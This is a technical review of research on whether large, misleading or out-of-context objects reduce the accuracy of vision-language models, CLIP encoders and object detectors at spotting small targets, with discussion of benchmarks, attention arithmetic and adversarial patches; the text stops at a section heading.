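All ten models in the study lost accuracy. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost the least, 1.2 percentage points, or about six questions out of 506. OpenVLThinker, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, lost the most, 12.8 points. GPT-4o lost 7.5 points and GPT-5 lost 3.6.

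Reasoning didn't protect the models. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL lost 4.0 points, against 1.2 for the ordinary version. The reasoning models handled blur, noise and other image damage about as well as their ordinary counterparts, so they don't seem to be worse at seeing in general. Bae and colleagues found something similar in Idis with Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with adjustable reasoning effort, which was less accurate on the high setting than on the low one. An operator who turns up the reasoning on a security system to make it more careful might therefore make it less accurate.

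In all ten models, wrong answers mentioned the distractor more often than right ones did. For GPT-5, 53.4% of wrong answers mentioned it, compared with 9.1% of right ones. The team attributes such errors to the distractor. That seems plausible, but a model that can't solve a problem may also use whatever is in the picture, and it would then mention the distractor even though the distractor didn't cause the error.

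Distract-Bench can't separate the effect of an addition's size from the effect of its meaning. The team didn't vary the size of the additions, and the editing instructions made them bright red and bold by default, so they were conspicuous as well as misleading. A test with an unlabeled red oval of the same size, placed somewhere harmless, would have helped to separate these explanations. The results support a warning about misleading labels and markings more than one about large objects.

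### Whole pictures with no bearing on the question

In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues used distractors that are both large and irrelevant. In one condition, they added a second, unrelated picture, such as a landscape, an abstract painting or an everyday object, to science questions that already had a picture.

Eleven of the fifteen models with a reported comparison did worse, by between 0.3 and 4.6 percentage points. The other four did better, three of them by more than six points, which is hard to explain as distraction. Irrelevant or misleading text usually hurt performance more. When the researchers added a hint to questions that had none, all fifteen models lost accuracy, by up to 9 points.

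In the text condition, the meaning of the text also mattered. Hints that contradicted the facts lowered the score of one reasoning model, VL-Rethinker, by about 3.0 points, while merely irrelevant hints lowered it by 1.3 and complete non sequiturs did not lower it. Similarly, in the Idis object task, a distractor did the most harm when it pointed to a wrong answer.

On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, adding an unrelated picture lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL from 67.2% to 57.0%, LLaVA from 56.5% to 47.8%, and GPT-4o from 61.3% to about 58%. Huynh and colleagues also found that irrelevant images lowered accuracy.

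A second picture is a poor substitute for a billboard, though, because it leaves the first picture unchanged, whereas a billboard shares the frame with the intruder. The model also has to determine which picture the question is about, which isn't necessary with a single-view security camera. Liu and colleagues didn't vary the size of anything inside the pictures, so the losses they reported can't be attributed to size.

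### Objects that don't suit their surroundings

A distractor could also cause errors by making the scene look like a different kind of place. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) studied the influence of surroundings by replacing the target object and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. In an office scene, for example, they might replace a laptop with another laptop, a different object that belongs in an office, or one that doesn't. The replacements were similar in real-world size to the originals, so size is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers gave each model the target's location and asked it to name the object there.

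Across the models, accuracy was about 80% for the original objects and for replacements of the same kind. It was about 50% for different objects that suited the scene well, and about 40% for those that suited it moderately or badly. Most of the drop came from switching to a different kind of object, perhaps because the new objects were harder to name or to draw convincingly. A poorer fit with the scene seems to account for roughly the last ten points.

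The researchers then covered the surroundings with visual noise. For objects that didn't suit the scene, accuracy kept improving as the noise increased to its maximum. So the surroundings had been reducing accuracy, even though the model had the target's exact location. When the noise covered the target instead, suitable surroundings helped the models predict what it was.

This kind of interference doesn't require a large object. A few props that made a fenced yard look like a film set might change how a model interprets a man with bolt cutters more than a single enormous blank board would. We can't tell from COOCo whether a model would still report the man, because the researchers used only photographs without people or animals.

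## Why image encoders favour large and central objects

A preference for large objects could begin in the image encoder, before a VLM produces any text. The best-studied encoder is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Many VLMs have used it or a close variant. CLIP trains two networks together on web images and their captions. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training pushes each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. To classify a photograph, a program compares the photograph's vector with those of candidate texts, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest.

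Image encoders may favour large objects because captions tend to name whatever dominates the picture, and because the encoder has to fit the whole picture into one vector.

### What captions teach

Someone who posts a photograph of a lorry with a man beside it may well write only "my new lorry". Training then gives the encoder little reason to record the man. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, offer a mathematical argument for why training tolerates such gaps. For each image, the training objective rewards a high value of

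exp(similarity to own caption) ÷ [exp(similarity to own caption) + Σ exp(similarity to each other caption)]

Suppose an image is compared with its own caption and b others, and the contents of the captions vary independently along a great many dimensions. The image's similarity to its own caption is 1 and its similarity to each of the others is close to 0, so the softmax probability of the right caption approaches e ÷ (e + b). An encoder that ignores a few dimensions reaches the same value, because the rest are enough to tell the captions apart. This argument doesn't show that the encoder ignores small objects in particular, and real captions are far from independent.

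Abbasi and colleagues sampled 200,000 images from LAION, a collection of more than two billion captioned web images that developers have used to train versions of CLIP. A language model listed the objects in each caption, and a segmentation program measured their areas in the image. The largest object usually came early in the caption. But this result covers only objects that captions name, so it doesn't show how often captions leave out small objects, which would be more direct evidence.

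CLIP's text encoder similarly favours the first object in a sentence, and this preference grew as training went from 2 billion to 10 billion samples. Two sentence encoders trained on text alone slightly favoured the last of four objects instead. CLIP's preference was stronger for first objects larger than a car than for those smaller than a school bag. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the image encoder's preference for large objects spreads to the text encoder during training. The results fit this explanation, though words for large and small things may also differ in other ways.

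### A simplified model of pooling

The transformer versions of CLIP add a class token to the image tokens. This token gathers information from the others through attention, and its final vector usually represents the whole image. Compressing many vectors into one in this way is called pooling.

The simplest form of pooling is an average. Suppose a picture contains only a target and a distractor, each with a vector of length one, and the two vectors are at right angles because the objects are unrelated. If the target covers a share s of the area, the image vector is s times the target's vector plus (1 − s) times the distractor's. Its cosine similarity to the target is

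s ÷ √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The similarity to the target is 0.71 when the two objects cover equal areas, 0.11 when the target covers a tenth and 0.01 when it covers a hundredth. At s = 0.1, the similarity to the distractor is 0.99. For the pedestrian and the board at 15 m, s and the similarity to the target are both about 0.013.

Averaging by area explains why an encoder represents small targets weakly, but it doesn't predict that adding a large object makes matters worse. The model seems to support that warning only because it leaves out the background. Suppose a target covers 1% of the frame and an unrelated background covers the rest. The similarity to the target is already 0.010 without a distractor. If a board then covers a fifth of the frame, hiding only background, the similarity rises slightly to 0.012, because the other 99% no longer points in a single direction.

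The prediction changes if the encoder gives plain background less weight than objects. If it ignores background completely, the same board lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.05. The harm a board does therefore depends on how much more weight the encoder gives it than the tarmac or sky it replaces.

Real encoders also differ from the model in that their attention weights depend on content as well as area, and their tokens exchange information over many layers before pooling. Abbasi and colleagues measured the class token's attention in 8,000 pictures, each with one large and two small objects, and found that the large object received more attention. But a large object covers more tokens, so it would receive more in total even if every token got the same amount.

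The number of objects matters as well as their size. In the averaging model, a picture's similarity to each of n equally large, unrelated objects is 1 ÷ √n, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports a similar decline in CLIP. As a picture gained objects, its vector moved away from each object's label, and beyond six to eight objects it was about as close to those labels as the vectors of random noise images were. A cluttered yard might therefore hide an intruder from CLIP even without a large distractor.

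An image vector can have a low similarity to a caption and still contain the information the caption describes. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image vectors. In computer-generated scenes, accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, still well above chance. A program that only compares the image vector with a caption could therefore miss information that a trained classifier would find.

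### Measurements of the size bias

Abbasi and colleagues tested CLIP's bias toward large objects with ComCO, a set of about 190,000 computer-generated pictures. Each picture shows two to five everyday objects, one of which is deliberately larger than the rest and varies in position. They compared each picture's vector with the vectors of single-object pictures and noted which object was closest. They also ran this test on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and repeated the COCO test with the objects' names in place of pictures.

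The table gives the percentage of retrieved objects that were the largest of four. With no preference for size, it would be about 25%.

| Model | ComCO | COCO, matched to pictures | COCO, matched to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 65.2 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 85.5 | 39.4 | 45.5 |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 85.2 | 36.7 | 46.6 |
| CLIP with a RoBERTa text encoder | 87.4 | 36.7 | 44.7 |
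| SigLIP | 77.7 | 36.6 | 47.1 |
| NegCLIP | 61.7 | 44.0 | 49.0 |

Every model favoured the largest object, but much less in photographs (COCO) than in generated pictures (ComCO). The order of the models also nearly reversed. OpenAI's CLIP and NegCLIP had the weakest preference in ComCO and the strongest in COCO. NegCLIP is trained with deliberately confusing captions so that it notices more detail, but these results don't clearly show that such training reduces the preference for size.

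The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* reports a test with trained classifiers on ComCO pictures of two objects. For all eight models, the classifiers identified the large object at least 99.6% of the time, but the small one only 26% to 42% of the time. A preference for the centre is unlikely to explain this gap, because the large object's position varied.

But the researchers didn't test the classifiers on the small object alone at the same size, so the classifiers might have failed on it even without the large object.

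In another test, the models had to tell a true caption from one that named an absent object. Moving the largest object from the beginning of the true caption to the end, and the absent object to the end of the false one, lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 99.6% to 52.2% in ComCO and from 63.5% to 26.4% in COCO. This shows that the matching is fragile, but the change affected word order as well as the role of the large object. Abbasi and colleagues tried only one remedy, which also changed the text. They split each caption into one short caption per object and combined the vectors, which raised the 52.2% to 88.6% but left the image encoder's preference unchanged.

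### Objects away from the centre

An object's position has an effect separate from its size. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested 17 models of the CLIP family on 418 photographs of a household object on, under or beside a table or chair. The models had to choose whether each picture showed the object, the furniture, both, or something else. Objects on the furniture were usually near the centre of the picture, and those under or beside it were further out.

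All 17 models were less accurate on the off-centre objects. The drop ranged from 17.5 percentage points, for a large version of OpenAI's CLIP (from 94.2% to 76.7%), to 56.0 points, for a version of EVA-02 (from 89.5% to 33.5%). Larger models were generally more accurate, but the gap remained.

Chew and colleagues then controlled for size by placing a single small picture on a textured background, either in the middle or in the outer ring of a 7 × 7 grid. With the smallest pictures, four models averaged 25.5% in the middle and 22.1% at the edge, a far smaller gap than in the photographs. The photographs may have produced a larger gap because they also contained a table or chair, which competed with the off-centre object. If so, this would be some of the best evidence for distraction in an encoder. But the photographs differ from the grids in many other ways, and the researchers didn't photograph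 the same objects without the furniture.

The grids also show how hard small objects are to recognise. The pictures came from ten classes in each of three collections, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Even when the rest of the grid contained only texture, placing an object in the very middle raised average accuracy to only 25.5%.

To find where the information disappears, Chew and colleagues broke the image vector down into a weighted sum of word vectors. When a dog was in the centre of one photograph, "dog" was among the highest-weighted words, though "table" had more than three times its weight. When the dog was at the edge, "dog" dropped out of the top words. In another example, the class token attended mainly to a table, while ordinary image tokens still attended to a bottle and a wall socket. The researchers conclude that pooling loses information that the other tokens still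 hold. The examples fit that explanation, but there are only a few.

They tried two remedies, neither of which retrains the model. One draws red boxes around objects found by a separate detector. In the photographs, this raised average accuracy on off-centre objects by 7.7 points but lowered it on central objects by about 7 points, so the drop accounts for nearly half of the narrowing of the gap. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 40.0 points for one model to a loss of 10.1 for another. This remedy also adds little to a security system if the detector has already identified the intruder before CLIP sees the image.

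The other remedy stops the class token from attending to itself in the last layer and shares out that weight among the image tokens. It raised off-centre accuracy by 8.9 points on average in the four models tested, without lowering central accuracy. The image tokens keep their relative weights, so the change does not shift attention from the centre towards the edge. In the grids, this remedy left the gap unchanged, while the red boxes widened it from 3.5 to 4.8 points.

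### One dominant object

In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that CLIP typically identified only about one category per COCO photograph, although the photographs contain 2.9 labelled categories on average. This may be partly because the researchers converted CLIP's scores into probabilities that add up to one across all the labels, so at most one label could get more than half.

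The dominant object isn't always the largest. The ten COCO categories in which CLIP's top choice was least often right included refrigerators as well as toothbrushes and handbags. Chen and colleagues argue that objects in these categories are usually secondary to the main subject of the scene. "Person" was the easiest category, but when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominated a picture, the region that CLIP relied on for "person" was often in an unexpected place. In one example, CLIP treated a person as part of a motorcycle.

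Their remedy has two stages. In the "cutting" stage, CLIP scores each label on the whole training picture and on 20 random crops of it. The method slightly lowers the scores from crops, then keeps the highest score for each label. A crop can make a small object fill more of the view and leave out the dominant one. On COCO, this raised the mean average precision of the automatically generated labels from 64.9% to 70.6%. This measure rewards ranking pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

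In the "sewing" stage, the researchers paste pictures with one clear subject into other pictures, combine their labels, and train a small additional network on the results. The final model reached 72.5% on COCO's test pictures, compared with 78.5% for a network trained with full human labels. It reported 3.4 objects per picture, while people had labelled 2.9, so it may sometimes report things that aren't there.

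The encoder stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues removed its pooling layer and trained the additional network on the whole grid of features, so the grid must already have contained the information about secondary objects. But removing the layer wasn't enough by itself. On VOC 2012, another dataset, training without the pasted pictures gave 88.6%, while the full method gave 91.4%. This suggests that an encoder's preference for dominant objects partly reflects what its users have trained the later layers to output.

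There is also evidence that encoders do not simply follow whatever stands out. *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced* (Opiełka, Loke and Scholte, 2024) varied salience and meaning separately in pictures and found that neural networks suppress salience in their early layers. CLIP's training with captions strengthened this suppression in convolutional networks. It also strengthened the encoding of meaning in both convolutional networks and transformers. A garish board may therefore influence CLIP less than its colours suggest, but it could still affect the image vector through its size, which is distinct from salience, or through what it depicts.

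### What reaches a vision-language model

Most VLMs don't rely on one pooled vector. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how several models of that period receive images. LLaVA-1.5 converts the encoder's features and passes them to the language model. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP first condense the features into a fixed-size representation. Fuyu-8B has no separate encoder and feeds pixel information straight into the language model.

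A VLM that receives every image token can keep details that pooling would lose. If three tokens out of several hundred represent a man at a fence, the model can give those three a large weight when asked "Is there a person?", whatever the other tokens contain. CLIP's pooled vector fixes the man's contribution before the question is asked.

*Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) trained classifiers to identify a picture's main object from the encoder's tokens, and compared objects that the model's own caption mentioned with objects it omitted. Accuracy was 1 for mentioned objects and 0.87 for omitted ones with the class token, and 0.99 and 0.93 with averaged tokens. The encoder had usually recorded even the omitted objects, which supports the distinction between leaving something out of a description and failing to detect it.

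A VLM may not use every token it has access to. The language model also learns from captions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the image-text pairs used to train VLMs mostly describe the main objects in a picture, which are often larger. A preference for large objects could therefore arise at this stage even if the encoder had none.

### Large distractors and small targets

As the pedestrian example showed, a target can be too small to recognise even without a distractor. Either distraction or small size could make accuracy fall as the target's share of the image shrinks, so that pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

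Zhang and colleagues tested seven VLMs on two sets of questions, one about objects in photographs and one about written text in them. They sorted the questions into five groups by the size of the target. All seven models did worse on small targets. BLIP-2's accuracy differed across the groups by 16.7 percentage points for objects and 21.8 for text, and GPT-4V's by 7.3 and 9.1. But pictures in the smallest group also contained more other objects, an average of 19.2 compared with 14.6 in the largest group, and about twice as much irrelevant text, which may explain part of the difference.

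To separate the causes, the researchers had five open models read numbers of three, five and seven digits, printed on a white background so that nothing competed with the target. They first varied the detail in the digits while keeping the digits' size in the image fixed. Accuracy improved sharply up to a font size of about eight pixels, roughly where people can read the digits too, and then levelled off.

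Enlarging the digits by up to 5.5 times, without adding detail, improved the performance of most of the models, though LLaVA-1.5 changed little. So small digits caused errors even when they were detailed enough to read and no distractor was present. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been trained on a large collection of text images, read the small digits about as well as the large ones, which suggests that training can remove much of the problem.

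Other numbers in the picture could also reduce accuracy, but they resembled the target and so could be mistaken for it, unlike a blank board next to a pedestrian.

Researchers can test whether a model misses a target because of the target's size or because of the distractor by showing the same target with and without the distractor at the same resolution. If they enlarge the frame to fit a board, for example, the software could shrink the pedestrian when it resizes the picture. Repeating the comparison with targets of several sizes shows the smallest target that the model reliably reports in each condition. If that minimum size is the same in both conditions, the misses come from the target's size, but if it is larger with the distractor present, the distractor is making the model miss targets it would otherwise report.

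*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs could find the one circle that was larger than the rest and say which quarter of the picture it was in. When the circle was much larger, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time, and its accuracy stayed about the same as the number of other circles rose from 0 to 49. When it was only slightly larger, accuracy averaged 43% and fell as circles were added. People showed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better with larger targets, but its accuracy fell as circles were added. Llama 3.2 did poorly throughout.

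In another test, the models searched for a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. GPT-4o averaged 85% accuracy with up to 99 distractors when the target had its own colour. When it had to recognise the target by shape, or by shape and colour together, accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew. Training GPT-4o on as few as 100 examples of the shape task substantially improved its accuracy, even on displays with more distractors than any in the training examples.

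These results show that a difference in size can guide a VLM's search, and that many small distractors can hinder it when the target is hard to tell apart from them. But the large circle was always the target. A closer test of the warning would have the model look for a small red circle among small blue ones, with and without one enormous blue circle.

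## Objects pasted into scenes and their effect on object detectors

An object detector can detect several objects in one picture, such as a lorry and the pedestrian beside it, but adding an object can change what it detects elsewhere in the picture. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) gave an early demonstration of this with ordinary objects cut from photographs.

### Pasting an elephant into a living room

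The researchers used photographs from COCO, whose annotators have outlined the objects. They cut an object out of one photograph along its outline and pasted it into another, leaving all other pixels unchanged. They moved the object across the picture in steps of ten pixels, keeping it entirely inside the frame. A typical photograph gave about a thousand test images, and the researchers compared the detections in each with those in the original.

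In one example from "The Elephant in the Room", Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a living room scene. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book at some positions, and it relabelled a real chair as a couch. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that such changes affected even objects that the elephant didn't overlap.

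The researchers repeated the procedure with randomly chosen pairs of photographs and five detectors: two versions of Faster R-CNN, two of Mask R-CNN and a small, fast model called SSD. Even the strongest detector made errors, such as detecting a couch under the table after they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs.

The researchers tried many positions for the object but, unlike the makers of adversarial patches, never tuned its appearance against a detector. The experiment therefore meets the attack's requirement for an ordinary object. It provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the researchers discarded objects that were too large to move around the picture or too small to recognise out of context. They don't state the size limits or compare large objects with small ones, so they may have excluded the distractors most like a billboard.

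### What the matching score counts

To measure how common the effect was, the researchers took 29 images and moved an object across each in steps of five pixels. At each position, they paired the original boxes with new boxes of the same class in the way that gave the most overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score for the position is

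S = sum of the overlaps of the paired boxes ÷ max(number of new boxes − 1, number of original boxes)

Subtracting one allows for the box around the pasted object. A score of 1 means that every original box is still there, exactly where it was. The researchers counted a position as affected if its score fell below a threshold. The table gives the percentage of affected positions:

| Positions included | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
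|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| No object covered by more than a fifth | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| No object covered at all | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object disturbed the detections at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% when it covered none of the original objects. Occlusion therefore seems to explain most of the disturbance. The proposed attack leaves the target uncovered, so the 4.5% figure is the relevant one.

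The 4.5% figure is not the rate of missed targets, which could be higher or lower. Suppose a detector finds four objects in a street, including a pedestrian. After someone pastes in a board, the detector reports the board and three of the original objects, with their boxes unchanged, but not the pedestrian. The score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, so the position doesn't count as affected at a threshold of 0.5. If the detector instead keeps all four objects but shifts every box so that it overlaps the old one by 0.45, the position does count. False boxes also lower the score.

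The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold. The text applies it to the whole score, but the results caption describes it as the minimum overlap for pairing two boxes. Under the caption's definition, losing the pedestrian might be enough to count. The paper also reports averages over only 29 images, with no measure of spread, so a few fragile scenes could account for much of the effect.

### How an object could affect boxes it doesn't touch

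Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that most of the errors come from feature interference. A detector like Faster R-CNN first converts the picture into a grid of features, then combines the features inside a rectangle to decide what the rectangle contains. A rectangle around a cat also includes some of the background. Each feature depends on a wide area of the picture, so the combined features also carry information from outside the rectangle. An object pasted nearby can therefore change the features used to classify the cat without covering any of it.

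They illustrated this with a picture in which another detector, YOLOv3, labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". So pixels that didn't belong to the cat affected its label, whether they were inside or outside the box. This was only one picture, though, and the detector mislabelled the cat rather than missing it.

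A second possible cause is the removal of duplicate boxes. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for the same object, keep the most confident one and delete the others. If a board partly covers a parked car and the detector misses that car, it may now keep a neighbouring box that it had deleted because of the car's box, and delete another box that overlaps this one. Such changes could spread along a row of cars to one far from the board. But this chain starts with partial occlusion, so it poorly explains cases in which the pasted object covered nothing. It should also matter less in DETR-family transformer detectors, which are trained to report each object once and generally don't need this step.

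Learned context could also play a part. Detectors learn which objects tend to appear together, and in one test image a detector reported a person near a pasted keyboard. An elephant, by contrast, might make a cup seem less likely. The researchers also copied objects to other places in the same photograph to avoid unfamiliar combinations. Detectors still made errors, such as labeling a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. Unfamiliar combinations therefore can't explain every error, although a copied object can still end up in an odd place.

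Finally, pasting leaves abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs, and the detector may be reacting to those. This explanation would weaken the warning about attackers the most, because a real billboard has no pasted edges.

### Placing the object near the target

If feature interference is the main cause, an added object should do more harm close to the target. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) provides some evidence that it does. The paper introduces MetaOD, a program that pastes an object into a photograph without overlapping anything the detector has found there, then checks whether all other detections stay the same. MetaOD resizes each pasted object to match others of its kind in the picture, so it doesn't test unusually large ones.

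In a trial with eight detectors and 50 photographs, pasting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, while pasting it in a random position caused 1,454. The main test used the same detectors, four of which were commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Errors appeared in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%.

MetaOD's search method inflates this percentage. When a position caused an error, the program moved the object towards the middle of the scene's objects to find more positions that caused errors. The totals include 9,386 images from this search, all of them failures. Without them, the rate is 28,959 out of 282,820, or 10.2%, and even in those images the program deliberately placed the object near a target.

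Wang and Su also counted any change to the other detections as an error, apart from small shifts in their boxes. A manual check of about 800 images found only missed objects and false detections, but the results don't include separate totals. In one published example, adding a vehicle to a street made a detector stop detecting a cyclist and several cars. This is the kind of failure the warning describes, though the example was chosen partly for readability.

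### Where open-vocabulary detectors miss objects

These experiments used detectors from 2019 or earlier. Many newer ones are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for the objects named in a text prompt. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas et al., 2025) tested four of them, including Grounding DINO, on objects painted into street scenes by an image generator. The painted objects were the targets, so the results don't show whether adding them made the detectors miss anything else.

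With the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO missed 9% of real obstacles (17 of 179) and 26% of painted ones (934 of 3,539). With the shorter prompt "object", it missed 14% of real obstacles and 16% of painted ones. These rates were measured at a low confidence threshold, at which the detector also returned thousands of false boxes.

The same scenes kept causing misses even when the generator painted different objects into them. The objects in each scene had all been in the same place, so Mütze and colleagues suspected that position was responsible. They made 2,000 copies of each of several scenes, placing an object at a random spot on the road in each copy. The misses clustered in particular areas, both in scenes that had seemed easy and in those that had seemed hard. The clusters remained when the object was always a robot. They conclude that an object's position influences detection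 more than its meaning does.

In the experiment with random objects, the boxes were all 100 by 130 pixels, so size differences are unlikely to explain the clusters. The areas of poor detection changed with the scene, the prompt and the model. An intruder might therefore go unnoticed just by standing in a part of the frame where detection is poor. Anyone testing a distractor has to keep the target in exactly the same place with and without it.

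### Transformer-based detectors in unusual surroundings

Current transformer-based detectors still depend on an object's surroundings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) took photographs with a single annotated object and moved the object onto a different background, chosen to contain nothing else a detector would report. Missed objects increased by 90% for Deformable DETR, 152% for D-FINE and 184% for RF-DETR, which all use transformers, and by 227% for the older Faster R-CNN. False detections became less common.

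The detectors often proposed no box for the missed object, even at low confidence. Making the system more sensitive by lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovered only some of the missed objects.

Pasted edges probably don't explain all of this, because the pattern remained when the researchers changed how they blended the object into its background. They also found it in unaltered photographs, where detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects among the fifth of objects with the least typical surroundings than among the middle fifth, although unusual photographs may be harder for other reasons too.

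The researchers also replaced backgrounds with a single solid colour, which increased misses by an average of only 13%. These pictures could contain several objects, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for photographic backgrounds. The result still gives some reason to expect a large blank board to do limited harm, since the board also replaces part of the scene with a plain surface.

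In *Stranger Things*, which is more relevant to added objects, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create scenes with one main object and up to five companions. Typical companions often appear with the main object in COCO photographs, as a microwave does with a toaster, while atypical ones rarely or never do. The table shows two transformer-based detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects, places their boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

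| Detector | Scenes | No companions | Four companions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO | Typical | 90.8 | 85.5 | 5.3 |
| Co-DINO | Atypical | 87.9 | 77.3 | 10.6 |
| Grounding DINO | Typical | 94.9 | 90.9 | 4.0 |
| Grounding DINO | Atypical | 95.0 | 87.2 | 7.8 |

Both detectors did worse in scenes with companion objects, and the drop was about twice as large when the companions were atypical. But the score covers every object in the scene, so the detectors may have made errors on the companions rather than missing the main object because of them. The researchers also generated each scene separately instead of adding companions to an existing one.

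The researchers didn't vary the companions' size, but they did test small main objects, whose boxes covered at most 4% of the picture, next to a single companion. Co-DINO scored 87.2 on these small objects when the companion was typical and 85.0 when it was atypical. For main objects of any size, the corresponding scores were 90.5 and 87.0. Small objects were somewhat harder to detect, but there is no sign that an atypical companion reduced their detection more.

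The clearest evidence that other objects in a scene can interfere with identifying the main one comes from a model that Gairola and colleagues built on the DINOv3 image encoder. It labels the whole picture without drawing boxes. In an early version of their test, it identified the main object in 98% of scenes where the object was alone, but in only 67% of scenes where the accompanying objects never appear with it in COCO. People named the main object in 98.3% and 97.3% of these scenes, respectively, so it was still easy to see.

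Much of this weakness seems to come from the training images. After training on photographs with real and generated objects pasted in at random, the labelling model identified the main object in 96% of the scenes with unfamiliar accompanying objects. Similar training raised Co-DINO's score from 77.3 to 86.3 in scenes with four atypical accompanying objects.

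## Patterns optimised to capture attention

An ordinary object pasted where it covered nothing disturbed a detector's results at only a small share of positions. An adversarial patch in the same place can do far more damage, because software has repeatedly altered its pattern and kept the changes that worsen the model's output. Experiments with such patches show how much an irrelevant object in the frame can disrupt a model when the object is tuned to do so, though they don't test the attack in the warning.

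### Suppressing detections across the picture

Most early patches against object detectors went on the object the attacker wanted to hide. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, tried to suppress detection of every object in view with a single patch that could be placed anywhere. They had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, and tested the patch at random positions in COCO photographs, where it covered roughly 4% to 8% of each image.

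At YOLOv3's default confidence threshold for live video, mean average precision fell from 40.9% to 7.2%. At a threshold low enough to keep almost every candidate box, it fell from 55.4% to 13.8%, so lowering the threshold couldn't have recovered most of the lost accuracy. The highest remaining score for any class at the default threshold was 23.1%, for people.

These figures include some occlusion, because a patch at a random position sometimes covers an object. Comparison with DPatch, an older method, roughly indicates how much of the loss came from tuning. When Lee and Kolter restricted DPatch to colours that an image can contain, its patch, which was the same size, lowered the default-threshold score by only about 14 points, to 26.8%, probably in part through occlusion. They describe it as barely more effective than a random image. Effective tuning lowered the score by another 20 points.

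The researchers also printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections in live video, even of moving objects, but had less effect on distant objects. When the patch was off to the side, it had to be larger to suppress detections of distant objects, and it still failed to suppress the detector's most confident detections. The demonstration did not include a count of successes and failures.

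YOLOv3 is a convolutional network and has no attention weights to capture, but the patch had a similar effect by attracting most of the detector's candidate boxes.

### The attention formula

In a transformer, tokens compete for weight directly. The model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token i available to it:

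scoreᵢ = (q · kᵢ) ÷ √d

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key. The values are the vectors the model sums using these weights. Because of the exponential, adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7.

As an illustration with invented scores, suppose a picture has 100 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 99 score 0, that token receives 97% of the attention weight. If a large ordinary object instead supplies fifty tokens that score 1 each, and the other fifty score 0, the object's tokens together receive 73%.

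Both distractors easily draw the most attention when nothing else in the picture is relevant to the task. But if the task is to find a person, the token that shows the person should score higher. The table gives the attention shares when that token scores 5 and everything outside the person and the distractor scores 0.

| Distractor | Distractor's share | Person's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% |
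| Two tokens with score 1 | 2% | 59% |
| Fifty tokens with score 1 | 41% | 45% |
| Fifty tokens with score 3 | 84% | 12% |
| One token with score 8 | 92% | 5% |

The person keeps 45% of the attention weight when the large object is present, more than the object receives, but almost none when the single high-scoring token is present. The two-token distractor makes hardly any difference. It is about the size of the 3 m board at 15 m, which covers 2% of the frame.

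Size helps a distractor much less than score does. Matching a single token with score 8 would take about 1,100 tokens with score 1. Even if the large object filled the whole frame apart from the person, the person would keep 36% of the attention. Raising the score of the object's fifty tokens from 1 to 3 does far more harm. So the formula allows a large object to distract a model, but how much depends on the scores real objects get. A real transformer also repeats this computation in many layers, with several sets of weights in each, so a small share in one of these computations needn't make the model miss the person.

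### One token against the rest

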